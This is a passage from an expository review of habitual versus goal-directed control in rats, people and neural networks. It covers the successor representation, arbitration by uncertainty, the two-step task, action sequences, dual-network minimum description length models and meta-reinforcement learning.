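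A model-free learner would keep choosing the old starting state in both conditions, and a model-based learner would switch in both, so neither learner nor an average of the two would produce a difference between the conditions. The participants adjusted to both changes, but significantly better when the rewards had moved, as expected from a mixture of model-based control and the successor representation.

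A further condition, in which participants chose their own paths, tested whether people simply find it easier to learn about rewards than about transitions. A learner using the successor representation stores predictions based on its own behaviour, so it expects few visits to a state it has learned to avoid. If that state becomes valuable, the learner may overlook it, even though only a reward has changed. People did about as badly in this condition as when the transitions had changed, so greater ease in learning about rewards can't explain the result.

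A rat that relied on the successor representation would pass both standard tests of goal-directed control, because it would adjust to devaluation immediately and to free sucrose with experience. So when damage to the posterior dorsomedial striatum (DMS) abolishes both kinds of sensitivity, the rat may have lost either the ability to plan step by step or its stored predictions about where its actions lead. Few lesion experiments include a change of route that could distinguish the two.

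### Arbitration by uncertainty

If a rat has a model-free value of 0.8 and a model-based value of 0 for the same press, something must determine which one it acts on. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* that the rat acts on the value from the more certain controller. They linked the two algorithms to separate brain systems, with model-based evaluation in the prefrontal cortex and model-free values in the dorsolateral striatum (DLS).

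In their model, each controller assigns a probability to each possible value of every action. The variance of this distribution measures the controller's uncertainty. For each action, the model uses the average value from the controller with the lower variance, then chooses among the actions at random, with a bias towards those with higher values. Uncertainty here means uncertainty about the odds of reward, so there is none about the value of a press that is known to be rewarded exactly half the time.

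The two controllers are uncertain for different reasons. Model-based evaluation makes better use of experience, because anything the rat learns about the click immediately affects the calculated value of the lever. But Daw, Niv and Dayan assume that each step of the calculation adds some error. Looking up a stored value adds no such error, although the value takes longer to learn. Both controllers also allow for changes in the world, so old evidence gradually counts for less and some uncertainty always remains.

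As an invented example, suppose the variance early in training is 0.02 for the model-based value of pressing and 0.03 for the model-free value. The rat uses the model-based value and stops pressing for devalued sucrose. With more training, the variances might fall to 0.010 and 0.006. The rat then uses the model-free value and keeps pressing.

The researchers simulated a rat that had to press a lever and then enter the food tray. Model-free control took over the lever press after long training. The tray entry stayed under model-based control because it was one step from the food and needed less calculation. When the simulated rat had two actions that earned two foods, it had less experience of each, and its lever presses also stayed under model-based control.

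These results match the overtraining effect and Colwill and Rescorla's experiments with more than one food. They also match Coutureau and Killcross's finding that devaluation reduced overtrained rats' visits to the food tray but not their lever pressing, though Daw, Niv and Dayan find the evidence on tray visits less persuasive.

The model reproduces the general pattern of results but not the press rates of individual rats. It also depends heavily on the assumption that planning adds error. Without that assumption, nothing would make the model-based controller the less certain of the two, because it would use the same evidence more efficiently.

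Daw, Niv and Dayan justify separating the two controllers not by the simulated behaviour but by lesion experiments, in which each kind of control can replace the other after brain damage. They call the strict separation a simplification and suggest that the competition may really be between the dorsomedial and dorsolateral loops.

One prediction of the arbitration model could count strongly for or against it. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found that rats adjusted to a loss of hunger only if they had already eaten the food when not hungry. The usual explanation is that rats need this experience to learn the food's new value. In the model, the experience instead makes the model-based controller more certain, so that it can override the model-free one. Rats whose model-free system no longer works should therefore adjust without that experience.

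### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) goes beyond a single devaluation test. It introduces a task in which values change throughout, and every trial tests whether people take the changes into account.

Each of 17 participants completed 201 trials. Each trial began with a choice between two options, A and B. Option A led to one second-stage state on 70% of trials and to another on 30%, with the probabilities reversed for B. In each state, the participant chose between two more options and received money or nothing. The chance of winning with each of these four options drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so people had to keep learning.

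Suppose a participant chooses A, makes the rare transition to the state that usually follows B, and wins. A model-free learner that directly reinforces the first choice becomes more likely to choose A again. A model-based learner raises its estimate of the second-stage state's value. If that estimate rises by 0.1, the value of A rises by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and the value of B by 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the learner becomes more likely to choose B.

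| Previous trial | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat first choice | Repeat first choice |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat first choice | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat first choice |

A purely model-free learner therefore shows an effect of reward whatever the transition. Model-based control produces an interaction, in which a rare transition reverses the effect of reward. The participants showed both effects (p < 0.00000001 for reward and p < 0.00005 for the interaction). Individually, 14 people had a reliably positive reward effect and ten had a reliably positive interaction, including seven who had both. People also tended to repeat their first choice regardless of what had happened, which is consistent with a value-free habit, although a simple preference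 for one option could contribute.

Daw and colleagues then fitted a hybrid model that combines the two values:

Q = wQ(model-based) + (1 − w)Q(model-free)

The weight w ranges from 0, for someone who relies entirely on model-free values, to 1, for someone who relies entirely on model-based ones, and its median was 0.39. The hybrid explained the choices better than either algorithm alone. A later study of people with alcohol use disorder also found both effects, and w was not significantly related to the disorder's severity (*Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*).

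The equation separates model-free from model-based values, but in the brain scans, the prediction-error signal in the ventral striatum reflected both. Researchers had previously associated this signal with model-free learning, which ignores the structure of the task. The signal was also more model-based in people whose choices were more model-based. Daw and colleagues suggest that model-based predictions may help to train model-free ones, which would let a person store the results of planning and use them later without planning again.

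A value of w between 0 and 1 therefore describes a mixture of two formulas fitted to the choices, and doesn't show that two separate controllers are taking turns. The model-based part could also come from a learner that uses the successor representation. This learner would store that A usually leads to one state and B to the other, then combine these predictions with the latest rewards. It would also show the interaction, because the transition probabilities never change.

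### Strategies that mimic planning

Planning in the original two-step task brings almost no benefit. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a model-based and a model-free learner, each with the settings that won it the most rewards. The model-based learner won on 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8%, compared with 50% for choosing at random at both stages. Newer versions of the task reward planning more, according to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*. This is especially important for animals, which may settle for a simple routine if a complicated strategy brings no extra reward.

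Akam and colleagues therefore simplified the task. The common transition occurred on 80% of trials, and there was no choice at the second stage. One second-stage state gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped from time to time. The model-based learner now earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%. But the model-free learner also showed the interaction that is supposed to identify planning, even though it took no account of transitions.

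The cause was what the learner believed before the trial began. When it had a strong and correct preference for A, it usually chose A, which made rewarded common transitions and unrewarded rare ones more likely. It then tended to repeat A because of that preference, not because of what had just happened. The false sign of planning disappeared when the analysis accounted for whether the first choice was the better one at the time.

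The correction doesn't work for every strategy. Akam and colleagues also simulated a learner that treats the outcome of one trial as a cue for the next. The four possible cues are reward or no reward in each of the two second-stage states. The learner uses ordinary model-free learning to find which first choice works best after each cue. For example, if it has just been rewarded in the state that usually follows B, it chooses B. It therefore switches after a rare transition leads to a reward, as a planner would. Yet it doesn't use a model of the task when it chooses, and the researchers describe the strategy as essentially a fixed stimulus-response habit.

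An analysis of earlier trials reveals this strategy, because only the most recent trial affects the learner's choice. A more sophisticated learner, which is harder to detect, uses many past trials to infer which state is currently better. It then follows a fixed rule, choosing A when the state that usually follows A is better and B otherwise. In the simplified task, it won about as often as the model-based learner and behaved very similarly over many trials. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting both models to the simulated choices.

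These strategies are a greater concern for animals with long practice and for artificial networks trained on the task than for the original human experiments. The animals and networks have many opportunities to discover a reliable shortcut. In the human experiments, the instructions explained the structure of the task, and the interaction that the strategies produce is weaker or harder to learn.

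Choices can still reveal which algorithm produced them, provided the researcher considers the right candidates. Ger and colleagues simulated 100 learners with each of three models, including the hybrid and a value-free habit, and imagined laboratories that knew only one model each. They compared the predictions of each laboratory's model with those of a neural network that could learn many kinds of behaviour. For about 86% of learners, this comparison correctly showed whether the learner followed the laboratory's model or one unknown to it. A laboratory that fits only the hybrid will get a value of w for every participant, including those who follow neither of the hybrid's two algorithms.

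### A planner that ignores devaluation

Planning can also be mistaken for habit. *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* (Garrett, Allan and Daw, 2023) describes a simulated rat that always plans and has no stored action values or habits. The rat differs from the model-based learner above only in allowing that different rules may apply on different occasions. It sorts its experiences into contexts, learns a separate set of transitions for each, and uses cues such as the presence of a lever to infer which context it is in.

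The simulated rat was trained to press a lever for food for either 30 or 60 trials. The researchers then made it averse to the food by pairing the food with illness in the same chamber, without the lever. After 30 training trials, the averse rat pressed much less than a control rat that had experienced food and illness separately. After 60, the two no longer differed significantly (p = 0.16), and the averse rat pressed significantly more than it had after 30. A single controller that plans every press thus produced the overtraining effect.

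The extra training matters because it makes the illness more surprising. After 60 good experiences with the food, the simulated rat is more likely to conclude that it has entered a new context than that the old rules have changed. It learns that food leads to illness, but only in the new context. When the lever returns, the rat infers that it is back in the old context, where food is still good, and presses to get it.

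The simulated rat even passes the usual check on devaluation, refusing food when no lever is present because the situation resembles the one in which it became ill. An experimenter would therefore conclude that the lever pressing was a habit, but anyone who inspected the rat's calculations would find that it pressed because it expected food it would enjoy.

Garrett and colleagues don't claim that all apparent habits result from planning, and they acknowledge two results their model doesn't easily explain. One is insensitivity after the animal has eaten its fill, which Coutureau and Killcross found in overtrained rats. Fullness should itself signal a context in which food is less attractive. The other is insensitivity to contingency degradation, since a rat that inferred a new context would have no reason to expect pressing to work there.

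Lesion results are also hard for the model to explain. Overtrained rodents become goal-directed when the DLS stops working, and the model can account for this only if the DLS affects how animals sort their experiences into contexts. That is possible, but the simulations provide no evidence for it.

### Habits as sequences chosen by a planner

Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine proposed a different way for goal-directed control to produce habits. On their account, practice joins individual actions into sequences, and a planner then chooses among whole sequences as well as single actions. *Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) sets out the account and tests it in people and rats.

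A rat in a typical experiment presses the lever, visits the tray, eats, and returns to the lever. After enough repetition, visiting the tray and pressing the lever again may become one unit. The sucrose arrives in the middle of that unit. The planner assigns one value to the whole unit without re-evaluating the sucrose, so devaluing the sucrose doesn't change the planner's choice. When a rat sometimes has to press one lever and sometimes another, no fixed sequence follows the visit to the tray, so its actions should remain sensitive to devaluation.

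The arbitration model also predicts continued sensitivity with two levers, but for a different reason. In that model, the rat stays uncertain because action values may change and it has limited experience of each action. In the sequence account, only the variable order of the actions matters, so the rat should stay sensitive even if it believes nothing will change. An experiment could compare the accounts by separately varying the order of actions and the stability of rewards.

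Dezfouli and colleagues looked for action sequences in 15 people who performed 270 trials of a modified two-step task. Someone who has joined two choices into a sequence should complete the second even when a rare transition makes it inappropriate. After a reward, people who repeated their first choice also tended to repeat their second, even if they had landed in the other state. They didn't tend to repeat the second choice when they had changed the first, which argues against a general preference for the second response. Model-free learning alone doesn't predict this pattern.

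Action sequences can also explain the reward effect in the two-step task. If a rewarded sequence becomes more attractive, a person will repeat its first action whether the transition was common or rare. This looks like model-free control even though a planner chose the sequence. A learned cue can also mimic the model-based part of the task's signature, so both parts are ambiguous.

In the rat experiment, 20 animals earned about 450 sucrose rewards each, and half then acquired an aversion to sucrose. During the first five minutes of a test without sucrose, the two groups pressed equally (p = 0.91). During the next five, the averse rats pressed less (p = 0.016). Dezfouli and colleagues had predicted this change because sequences save time, and saving time is worth less when no rewards are arriving. They accept that the absence of sucrose may also have made the chamber seem like a different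 or less stable context, so the result doesn't distinguish their account from the others.

The sequence account fits the lesion evidence better than the context model does. Neurons in the DLS mark the beginning and end of practised sequences, and disabling the region can disrupt sequences as well as restore sensitivity to devaluation. A separate brain region could thus be necessary for habits because it stores or runs sequences that the goal-directed system selects, rather than because it makes competing decisions. The two kinds of control would then cooperate when a sequence starts and compete only if the goal-directed system acts to interrupt it.

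Sequences are harder to define when a rat can press, pause and explore as it likes. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* points out that such sessions have no marked trials to show where a sequence begins or ends. It instead treats behaviour as a network of possible responses, through which the animal searches for the shortest path to a reward. It explains habits by changes in the network's structure.

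A single model can also combine sequences and value-free habits. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* models a habit as a sequence that people strengthen by repeating it, regardless of reward. Learning the sequence made participants faster and more accurate overall, and it helped most when the next step in the sequence was also the response their goal required.

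## Simulations with one network or two

A neural network has to learn the calculation behind each choice, which a formal model specifies in advance. Psychologists and neuroscientists have used trained networks to explain how people and animals control routine behaviour. Their simulations can show that one network is enough to produce some behaviour, or that two networks will divide the work under certain conditions, but they can't show that a brain works the same way.

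### Making coffee with one network

Making coffee is a common test case because it is routine, but its steps can vary in order and some of them, such as adding sugar, also belong to making tea. In 2000, Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice published a model with the task's structure built in. Units at the bottom stood for simple actions, and units above them, called schemas, for larger parts of the task. Goal nodes controlled which schemas could activate the units below.

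Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, used a network with no schemas or goal nodes. At each step, it received the features of the object in view and of any object in its simulated hand, and it selected one of 19 actions, such as "pour" or "look at the spoon". A program then updated the simulated kitchen and supplied the next view. The network had 50 hidden units between input and output, and their activity also fed back into them at the next step. This feedback, which makes the network recurrent, was its only way of keeping track of what it had already done.

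The training examples included four versions of coffee making and two of tea making. The coffee versions differed in where the sugar came from and whether it went in before the cream, and one of them took 37 steps. The researchers also included 267 single-step examples of what is physically possible, so that the network could learn, for instance, that an empty hand has nothing to put down. After 20,000 passes through these examples, the network made no mistakes in 300 test runs. An input could signal "coffee" or "tea" on the first step only, and without that signal the network still completed one of the two drinks.

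Adding a packet of sugar required the same actions in response to the same views whether the drink was tea or coffee. The hidden units were in nearly the same state in both cases, but a small difference encoded which drink was being made and determined whether cream could come next. Small differences also encoded whether the coffee already contained sugar, which wasn't visible in the network's input. In another experiment, a network was retrained on the task of a waiter with three regular customers, and it correctly added no sugar, one spoonful or two. Its activity was similar during the steps that the versions shared, and it didn't need a separate sugar routine for each customer.

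Botvinick and Plaut then added random noise to the hidden activity to imitate distraction. At low levels of noise, the network usually completed each subtask correctly but chose the wrong one next. It added sugar twice, left out the cream, or put cream in tea. It was more likely to put cream in tea when coffee had been more common in training. The odds were 0.02 when tea had been five times as common as coffee, 0.07 when the two had been equally common, and 0.15 when coffee had been five times as common. People's absent-minded slips also tend to go from a less familiar routine to a more familiar one.

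In the simulation, noise in the middle of a subtask also caused more errors at the next transition than noise near its end, because the states for different contexts were most alike in the middle. This was a new prediction, and Botvinick and a colleague later found the same pattern when they interrupted people making coffee.

The network shows that a well-practised routine can have a hierarchical structure even when no part of the system corresponds to any level of the hierarchy. But it doesn't show that one network can handle both habit and goal-directed control. It learned to reproduce sequences, and nothing in it represents how much anyone wants sweet coffee. If the drinker came to dislike sugar, the network would keep adding it until someone retrained it or gave it an instruction it had already learned to follow.

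### What the critics objected to

Cooper and Shallice published a detailed critique in 2006. *The Goal Circuit Model* (Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, 2013) recounts one of their objections, which concerned the waiter. The network had to learn the variants from scratch, and nobody could tell a network trained to add one spoonful of sugar to add a second. A person can add the second spoonful the first time a customer asks. Cooper and Shallice argued that people reuse their ordinary coffee routine while a supervisory system has them repeat one part of it. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* also objects that the network can't account for the goal-directedness of human behaviour and that its training regime is implausible.

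In *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, Botvinick and Plaut (2006) replied that the critique had mistaken superficial details of their implementation for fundamental theoretical issues. But they agreed that action depends on two interacting systems, one for habits and one for goal-directed control, and they related their network to the habit system. Both sides therefore accepted two systems but disagreed about whether the habit system needs explicit schemas and goals.

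Cooper and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches. They kept the recurrent network and its 50 hidden units but added 18 goal units at three levels, from "make coffee" through "add sugar" to "get the spoon". The network received the current goals as input and predicted the next ones, which could feed back into it. An action could depend on the objects present, the network's memory of earlier steps and explicit goals.

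The researchers wanted the network to need less guidance from goals with practice, until it could do without it, as people seem to. Ordinary training would work against this, because a network that always receives goals learns to depend on them. So they supplied goals throughout the task on half of the training passes, and only on the first step on the other half. After 5,000 passes, the network completed about half of its drinks without further guidance, but over 95% when the researchers set the correct goals at every step. After 40,000 passes, it completed 95% even without that guidance.

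The harder test was whether goals could redirect an established routine. The network made coffee without sugar or without cream almost perfectly, although it had never been trained on either. When it had to make tea without sugar or add cream to tea, it succeeded in only 70% to 80% of attempts after moderate training, and further training didn't help. In training, the sugar and cream had gone into coffee in either order, but the sugar had always gone into tea at the same point, followed by drinking. A routine was harder to change with a goal when its steps had varied less in training.

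The network did worse on drinks with two sugars, and its success rates didn't reliably exceed 40%. One reason was that it had learned to take sugar only from a closed bowl, so for the second sugar it repeated the step of removing the lid, which was already off. When the researchers varied the starting state of the kitchen during training, success at coffee with two sugars rose from about 25% to about 75%.

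The goal circuit lets a single network follow a routine with or without instructions, but it is an incomplete model of goal-directed control. The researchers chose the correct goals for the new drinks and entered them step by step. They assumed that a supervisory system would do this in a person, but didn't simulate one. The network therefore shows how goals could direct a habit system, but not how a person works out that a drink should be different or stops wanting sugar.

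### Two networks and one objective

The simplest way to simulate both kinds of control is to build both by hand. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated people in 3D scenes. One component retrieves habits from a stored list, a second uses a language model to predict the consequences of possible actions, and an arbiter weighs the two. Such a system can look lifelike, but we can't use it to explain why anything would develop two kinds of control.

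In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) started with two recurrent networks of the same size and structure. Both received the same information, including the agent's last action and last reward. The control network chose the agent's actions. The default network also produced a probability for each action, but the control network's choice overrode its output. The researchers didn't assign either network a habitual or flexible role.

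They trained both networks with one objective, based on a principle called minimum description length. According to this principle, the best account of some data is the one that takes the least information to state, counting both the account itself and the exceptions to it. Here the data are the agent's own behaviour, the default network is the simple account, and the control network supplies the exceptions. With slightly simplified notation, training maximises

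E[R] − αD(π, π₀) − βC(π₀)

The first term, E[R], is the expected reward from the control network's choices. This term trains the control network to do the task well.

The second term penalises disagreement. π is the control network's set of action probabilities and π₀ is the default network's. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

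D(π, π₀) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / π₀(a)]

The sum covers all available actions a. Suppose the control network chooses left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. If the default network has the same probabilities, D is 0. If it gives each direction 0.5, D is about 0.37, and if it reverses the control network's probabilities, D is about 1.76. The weight α was usually 0.1, so these differences would reduce the agent's reward by about 0.04 and 0.18 units. Because of this term, the control network loses reward when it departs from the default, and the default network learns to copy the control network.

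The third term, C, penalises complexity in the default network alone. The researchers add random noise to each of its weights, in proportion to the weight's size, and the penalty favours more noise. The more noise a weight can tolerate, the less information it carries. Training therefore keeps the default network's weights precise only where precision helps it match the control network considerably better. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty and was usually 1.

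### How the two networks divided the work

In the navigation experiment, the agent moved through an 11-by-11 grid towards a goal identified in its input. The goal was in the top left corner in 90% of episodes and in the bottom right corner in the rest. After 30,000 episodes, the intact agent could reach either corner from anywhere. When Moskovitz and colleagues removed the control network and let the default network choose, the agent always went to the top left, whatever goal it was given.

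This division follows from the objective. A default network that always heads for the common goal is right 90% of the time and needs no weights to read the goal signal. The control network has no complexity penalty, so it can use the signal and incur the penalty for disagreeing with the default network in the remaining 10% of cases.

The researchers compare the agent without a control network to people with prefrontal damage, who may head for familiar places instead of the place they have been asked to find. The comparison is imperfect because frequent reminders of the goal improved navigation in the clinical case they cite, while the simulated agent received the goal at every step and still did not use it. The patient had evidently kept some ability to use a goal, an ability the default network never had.

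The second experiment used the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word in coloured ink and either read the word or name the ink colour. Naming the ink is harder when the two conflict, as when the word "red" appears in blue. During training, 80% of trials required reading and 20% required naming. The default network learned to respond to the word regardless of the ink or the instruction. The control network followed the instruction, and its output differed most from the default network's when it had to name an ink that conflicted with the word. The agent took longest to settle on a response in those trials, as people do.

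Practice could change which response was automatic. In a related simulation, an agent that had first learned to name colours was slower at a second naming task and more prone to interference from the colours. After about 44,000 trials of the second task, the pattern had reversed. This fits the idea that practice, rather than the kind of response, determines whether a response becomes a habit.

The two-step task separates model-based from model-free patterns of choice. The researchers used a version in which the usual transitions sometimes reversed and a signal showed which transitions currently applied. This version makes it harder to imitate planning with a fixed rule of the kind Akam and colleagues described. With one group of settings, the control network showed the model-based pattern and the default network showed the model-free one. Removing the control network moved the agent's behaviour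 away from the model-based pattern.

That clean division appeared with β at 100, the heaviest complexity penalty the researchers tried. They tested 54 combinations of settings, and across most of the range the networks showed mixtures of the two patterns. In one case they examined closely, each network was both significantly model-based and significantly model-free. Using two separate networks and penalizing only one therefore did not guarantee two distinct kinds of control.

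"Model-free" here also describes the default network's choices rather than how it makes them. The network learned by copying the control network, not by adjusting stored values after each reward. Its weights stayed fixed during each block of 100 trials, so any response to recent rewards had to come from its ongoing activity. The simulation shows two behavioural profiles and a separate part for each, but it doesn't show that the default network runs the model-free algorithm.

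### Overtraining, and removing the default network

The same objective can produce an effect of overtraining. In another simulation, pressing a lever earned a reward of 1 half the time, and not pressing always earned 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, pressing stopped earning anything. The longer the first phase had lasted, the more the agent was still pressing after 750 further trials. Moskovitz and colleagues explain that the control network learns to press quickly and the default network gradually copies it. Once the default network strongly favours pressing, the control network incurs the penalty for disagreement if it stops. Removing the default network reduced this persistence, much as damage to the dorsolateral striatum (DLS) makes overtrained rats more flexible.

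The researchers call this contingency degradation, but it is closer to extinction, because the agent didn't receive the lever's reward without pressing. They also ran a version in which the agent often earned the larger reward by not pressing, which resembles an omission schedule. They didn't simulate outcome devaluation, which would require some changes to the agent. Its reward is a single number, so it has no separate representation of sucrose that could lose its value while the lever is absent.

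The resemblance to DLS lesions is also weaker than it first appears. Silencing the DLS in an overtrained mouse immediately makes it sensitive to devaluation. In the simulation, the default network affects actions only by shaping what the control network learns, so removing the default network from a fully trained agent would not change the agent's next action, and any improvement would require further learning. The researchers note that their equations can also be read as having the control network output corrections to the default network's choice. Removing the default network could then have an immediate effect, but they didn't implement that version.

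These simulations show that two identical networks can take on different roles without anyone assigning them. But the researchers supplied two networks, gave only one of them (the default network) a complexity penalty, and let the other (the control network) choose the actions. Without the penalty, the default network could copy almost everything the control network did, and there would be little division of labour. The results help explain why a system with two pathways might specialise, but they don't show that a single network would split in two.

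### One network with two kinds of intention

In *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, Han, Li and colleagues (2023) instead separate habitual from goal-directed behaviour by one input, a pair of numbers they call the agent's intention. Their simulated robot uses the same main network for both kinds of behaviour, and the same policy network to turn the main network's activity into movements.

For habitual behaviour, the program draws the intention at random from a fixed distribution, the prior, which contains no information about goals. For goal-directed behaviour, it draws the intention from a second distribution, the posterior, which depends on the goal. These are the usual terms in Bayesian statistics for beliefs before and after receiving some information.

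The network also learns to predict what the robot will see. Part of its training minimises a quantity called free energy:

free energy = prediction error + D(posterior, prior)

D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term rewards intentions that help the network predict its observations, and the second keeps the posterior close to the prior. During training, the program computes the posterior using the robot's next observations. Reinforcement learning improves the robot's actions under the posterior. Because the two distributions stay close, those actions also work when the intention comes from the prior.

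The robot learns its habits first. To reach a new goal, the program keeps the network's weights fixed and searches for an intention that leads the network to predict the desired view. The policy network then produces the movements. Han and colleagues report that the robot can reach goals this way without further training. This works partly because the robot reuses the movement skills it acquired as habits.

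Han and colleagues' model, like the minimum description length model, penalises the distance between a choice that uses the goal and one that doesn't. In Moskovitz's simulations, the default network received the goal and learned to ignore it. Han and colleagues instead withhold the goal from the prior by design, so they haven't shown that training alone would produce habits that ignore goals.

The two models also suggest different lesion results. Disabling the search for an intention should leave Han's robot with habits but no goal-directed control. But no part of it could be removed to abolish habits and spare goal-directed control, because both depend on the same movement network and the prior is only a fixed distribution. Separate pathways therefore fit the rodent evidence more easily, since different lesions in rodents have opposite effects. Han's model may still be right about the later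 stages, where both kinds of control must use the same muscles.

"Habit" and "goal" also have slightly different meanings here. Habitual behaviour is whatever the robot has learned to do for reward when it has not been given a goal, and a goal is a place or view it is meant to reach. Neither definition depends on how the robot responds when an outcome loses its value.

### When a division would pay

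Moskovitz and colleagues argue that separating habit from goal-directed control helps an animal generalise. A simple default can't store the details of every task, so it keeps what the tasks share, which gives the animal a useful starting point for the next one. To test this, they trained agents to reach half the squares of a grid and then moved the goals to the other half. The agent with the complexity penalty found the shortest paths to the new goals sooner than one without it. The benefit depends on later tasks resembling earlier ones. When pressing a lever stops producing a reward, the same default makes the agent slower to adjust.

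Training methods for ordinary networks apply parts of this pressure. Engineers often penalise large weights, which favours simpler solutions, but they usually apply the penalty throughout the network, so it doesn't specifically push one part to stay simple while another becomes complex. When developers fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, they often penalise departures from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. The reference is as complex as the model being trained, and users never receive its answers, so this method has something like the second term of the objective but not the third.

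Speed is another reason for an animal to keep a separate habit system. This reason doesn't apply to a plain network, which uses as much computation for a familiar answer as for an unfamiliar one. It could apply to language models that write out their reasoning, because each extra step takes time, and training that penalises long answers would favour short ones for familiar questions. But a model could produce both short and long answers by running the same weights for fewer or more steps.

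The order of experience may also matter. Botvinick and Plaut had to mix their coffee, tea and single-step examples throughout training, because learning a new task by itself can overwrite an old one in this kind of network. They point to a theory in which the brain avoids this problem with two learning systems. A fast system in the medial temporal lobe stores new experiences and replays them, mixed with older ones, to a slower system in the cortex. Most artificial networks have less need for a second system because engineers can shuffle the training data, whereas an animal can't choose the order of its experiences. The theory's division between fast and slow learning differs from the division between goal-directed control and habit, although a gradual transfer from one system to the other could contribute to both.

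An ordinary network could still develop a division between habit and goal-directed control. Induction heads form without any special pressure to separate functions, and Moskovitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which a recurrent network with no second pathway learned to make model-based choices. But the reasons for separate systems in these simulations apply only weakly to a network trained as a single set of weights on shuffled data.

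## Training experiments: rigid and flexible behaviour from the same weights

Researchers have trained several networks that each behave rigidly in one situation and flexibly in another, without building separate systems into them. But the result of a devaluation test on such a network may depend less on how the network works than on how the experimenter conveys that the outcome has changed.

### Devaluing an outcome for a frozen network

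Consider a network that controls a simulated rat. Reinforcement learning has trained it to press a lever for sucrose worth 1, and its engineers have frozen the weights. The network computes a score z from its input and presses with probability

P(press) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the network's only input is a view of the lever, and after training it computes z = 2 whenever the lever is in view, so it presses with probability 0.88. The experimenter then devalues the sucrose by changing its reward in the training program from 1 to −1. The reward can affect the network only by changing its weights, which are now fixed. The network therefore receives the same input, computes the same z and keeps pressing with probability 0.88. This setup guarantees that it appears habitual, however many trials it was trained on.

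Becoming ill after drinking sucrose changes a rat's brain before it returns to the lever, but changing a number in the training program does not alter the frozen network, so the two tests are not equivalent.

A second network has an extra input, v, which is 1 when sucrose is desirable and 0 when it isn't. During training, v took both values, and pressing was rewarded only when v was 1. It might end up with z = 4v − 2. A third network has the same extra input, but v was always 1 during training. If the weight on v and the constant in the score both start at zero, each training step changes them by the same amount, and the network ends up with z = v + 1.

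| Network | Score z | P(press), sucrose valued | P(press), sucrose devalued | Devaluation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value absent from the input | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Value in the input, varied in training | 4v − 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Value in the input, constant in training | v + 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.09 |

All three networks press equally often while sucrose is valued. The third receives the new value but hardly responds to it, because the value never made a difference during its training.

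The second network adapts at once, but it may not be goal-directed. For this network, v could equally be a light that signals when to press, and nothing in the formula represents the fact that pressing produces sucrose. A better test would use two levers and many foods. The input would specify which lever produces which food, with new pairings each time, and would then give the new value of one food without mentioning its lever. The network would have to combine the two pieces of information, as a goal-directed rat does, to stop pressing the lever that produces that food.

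Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a devaluation test for AI agents, including language models that use tools. The experimenter could tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless, or could set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent. The second method can work only if the agent updates its weights during that phase or has a record of its rewards in its input. Otherwise, like the first network in the table, the agent cannot learn that the outcome has lost its value.

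### Fast learning inside fixed weights

A network can detect that a value has changed if its input includes its own recent actions and rewards. A team at Google DeepMind (2018) trained recurrent networks of this kind and then froze their weights. For most tasks, the network had 48 units designed to hold information over many steps. It received its current view, its last action and its last reward, and produced a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward.

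The networks learned at two speeds. The slow outer process was model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program compared the reward with the network's estimate and used the prediction error to adjust the weights. Each training episode presented a new variant of the task, such as two levers with different odds of reward, so no single response was always right. Over thousands of episodes, these adjustments produced a network that made good use of what it had seen earlier in the episode. This fast inner process happens entirely in the network's activity and continues when the weights are frozen. The researchers call the combination meta-reinforcement learning.

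When a network with frozen weights was given two new levers, it tried both and gradually settled on the better one. In another experiment, the odds sometimes stayed the same and sometimes changed often. The outer training process had a learning rate of 0.00005, but the rates that best described the frozen network's choices were orders of magnitude higher. The network also learned faster when the odds changed more often, as people do, although nobody had programmed it to adjust its learning rate.

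Networks don't always develop such a procedure fully. In a harder task, the network had to look around a simulated screen and find out which of two unfamiliar pictures earned a reward. Fourteen of 50 networks with the same design reached the highest level of performance, nearly always choosing correctly after a single trial with a new pair of pictures.

The team also used a simplified two-step task like the one Akam and colleagues simulated, with the same 80% chance of a common transition. One second-stage state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these probabilities had a 2.5% chance of swapping before each trial. The team trained the network on 10,000 episodes of 100 trials. After its weights were frozen, the network showed the model-based pattern, tending to switch its first choice after a win that followed a rare transition.

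The network's prediction errors also closely matched those of a planning algorithm (r² = 0.89) and were essentially unrelated to the part of a model-free learner's errors that the planner didn't share. All eight networks trained with different random starting points behaved similarly.

The program therefore trained this network with a model-free method, but the trained network behaved in a model-based way. A system trained with stored reward predictions does not have to use them to make its choices.

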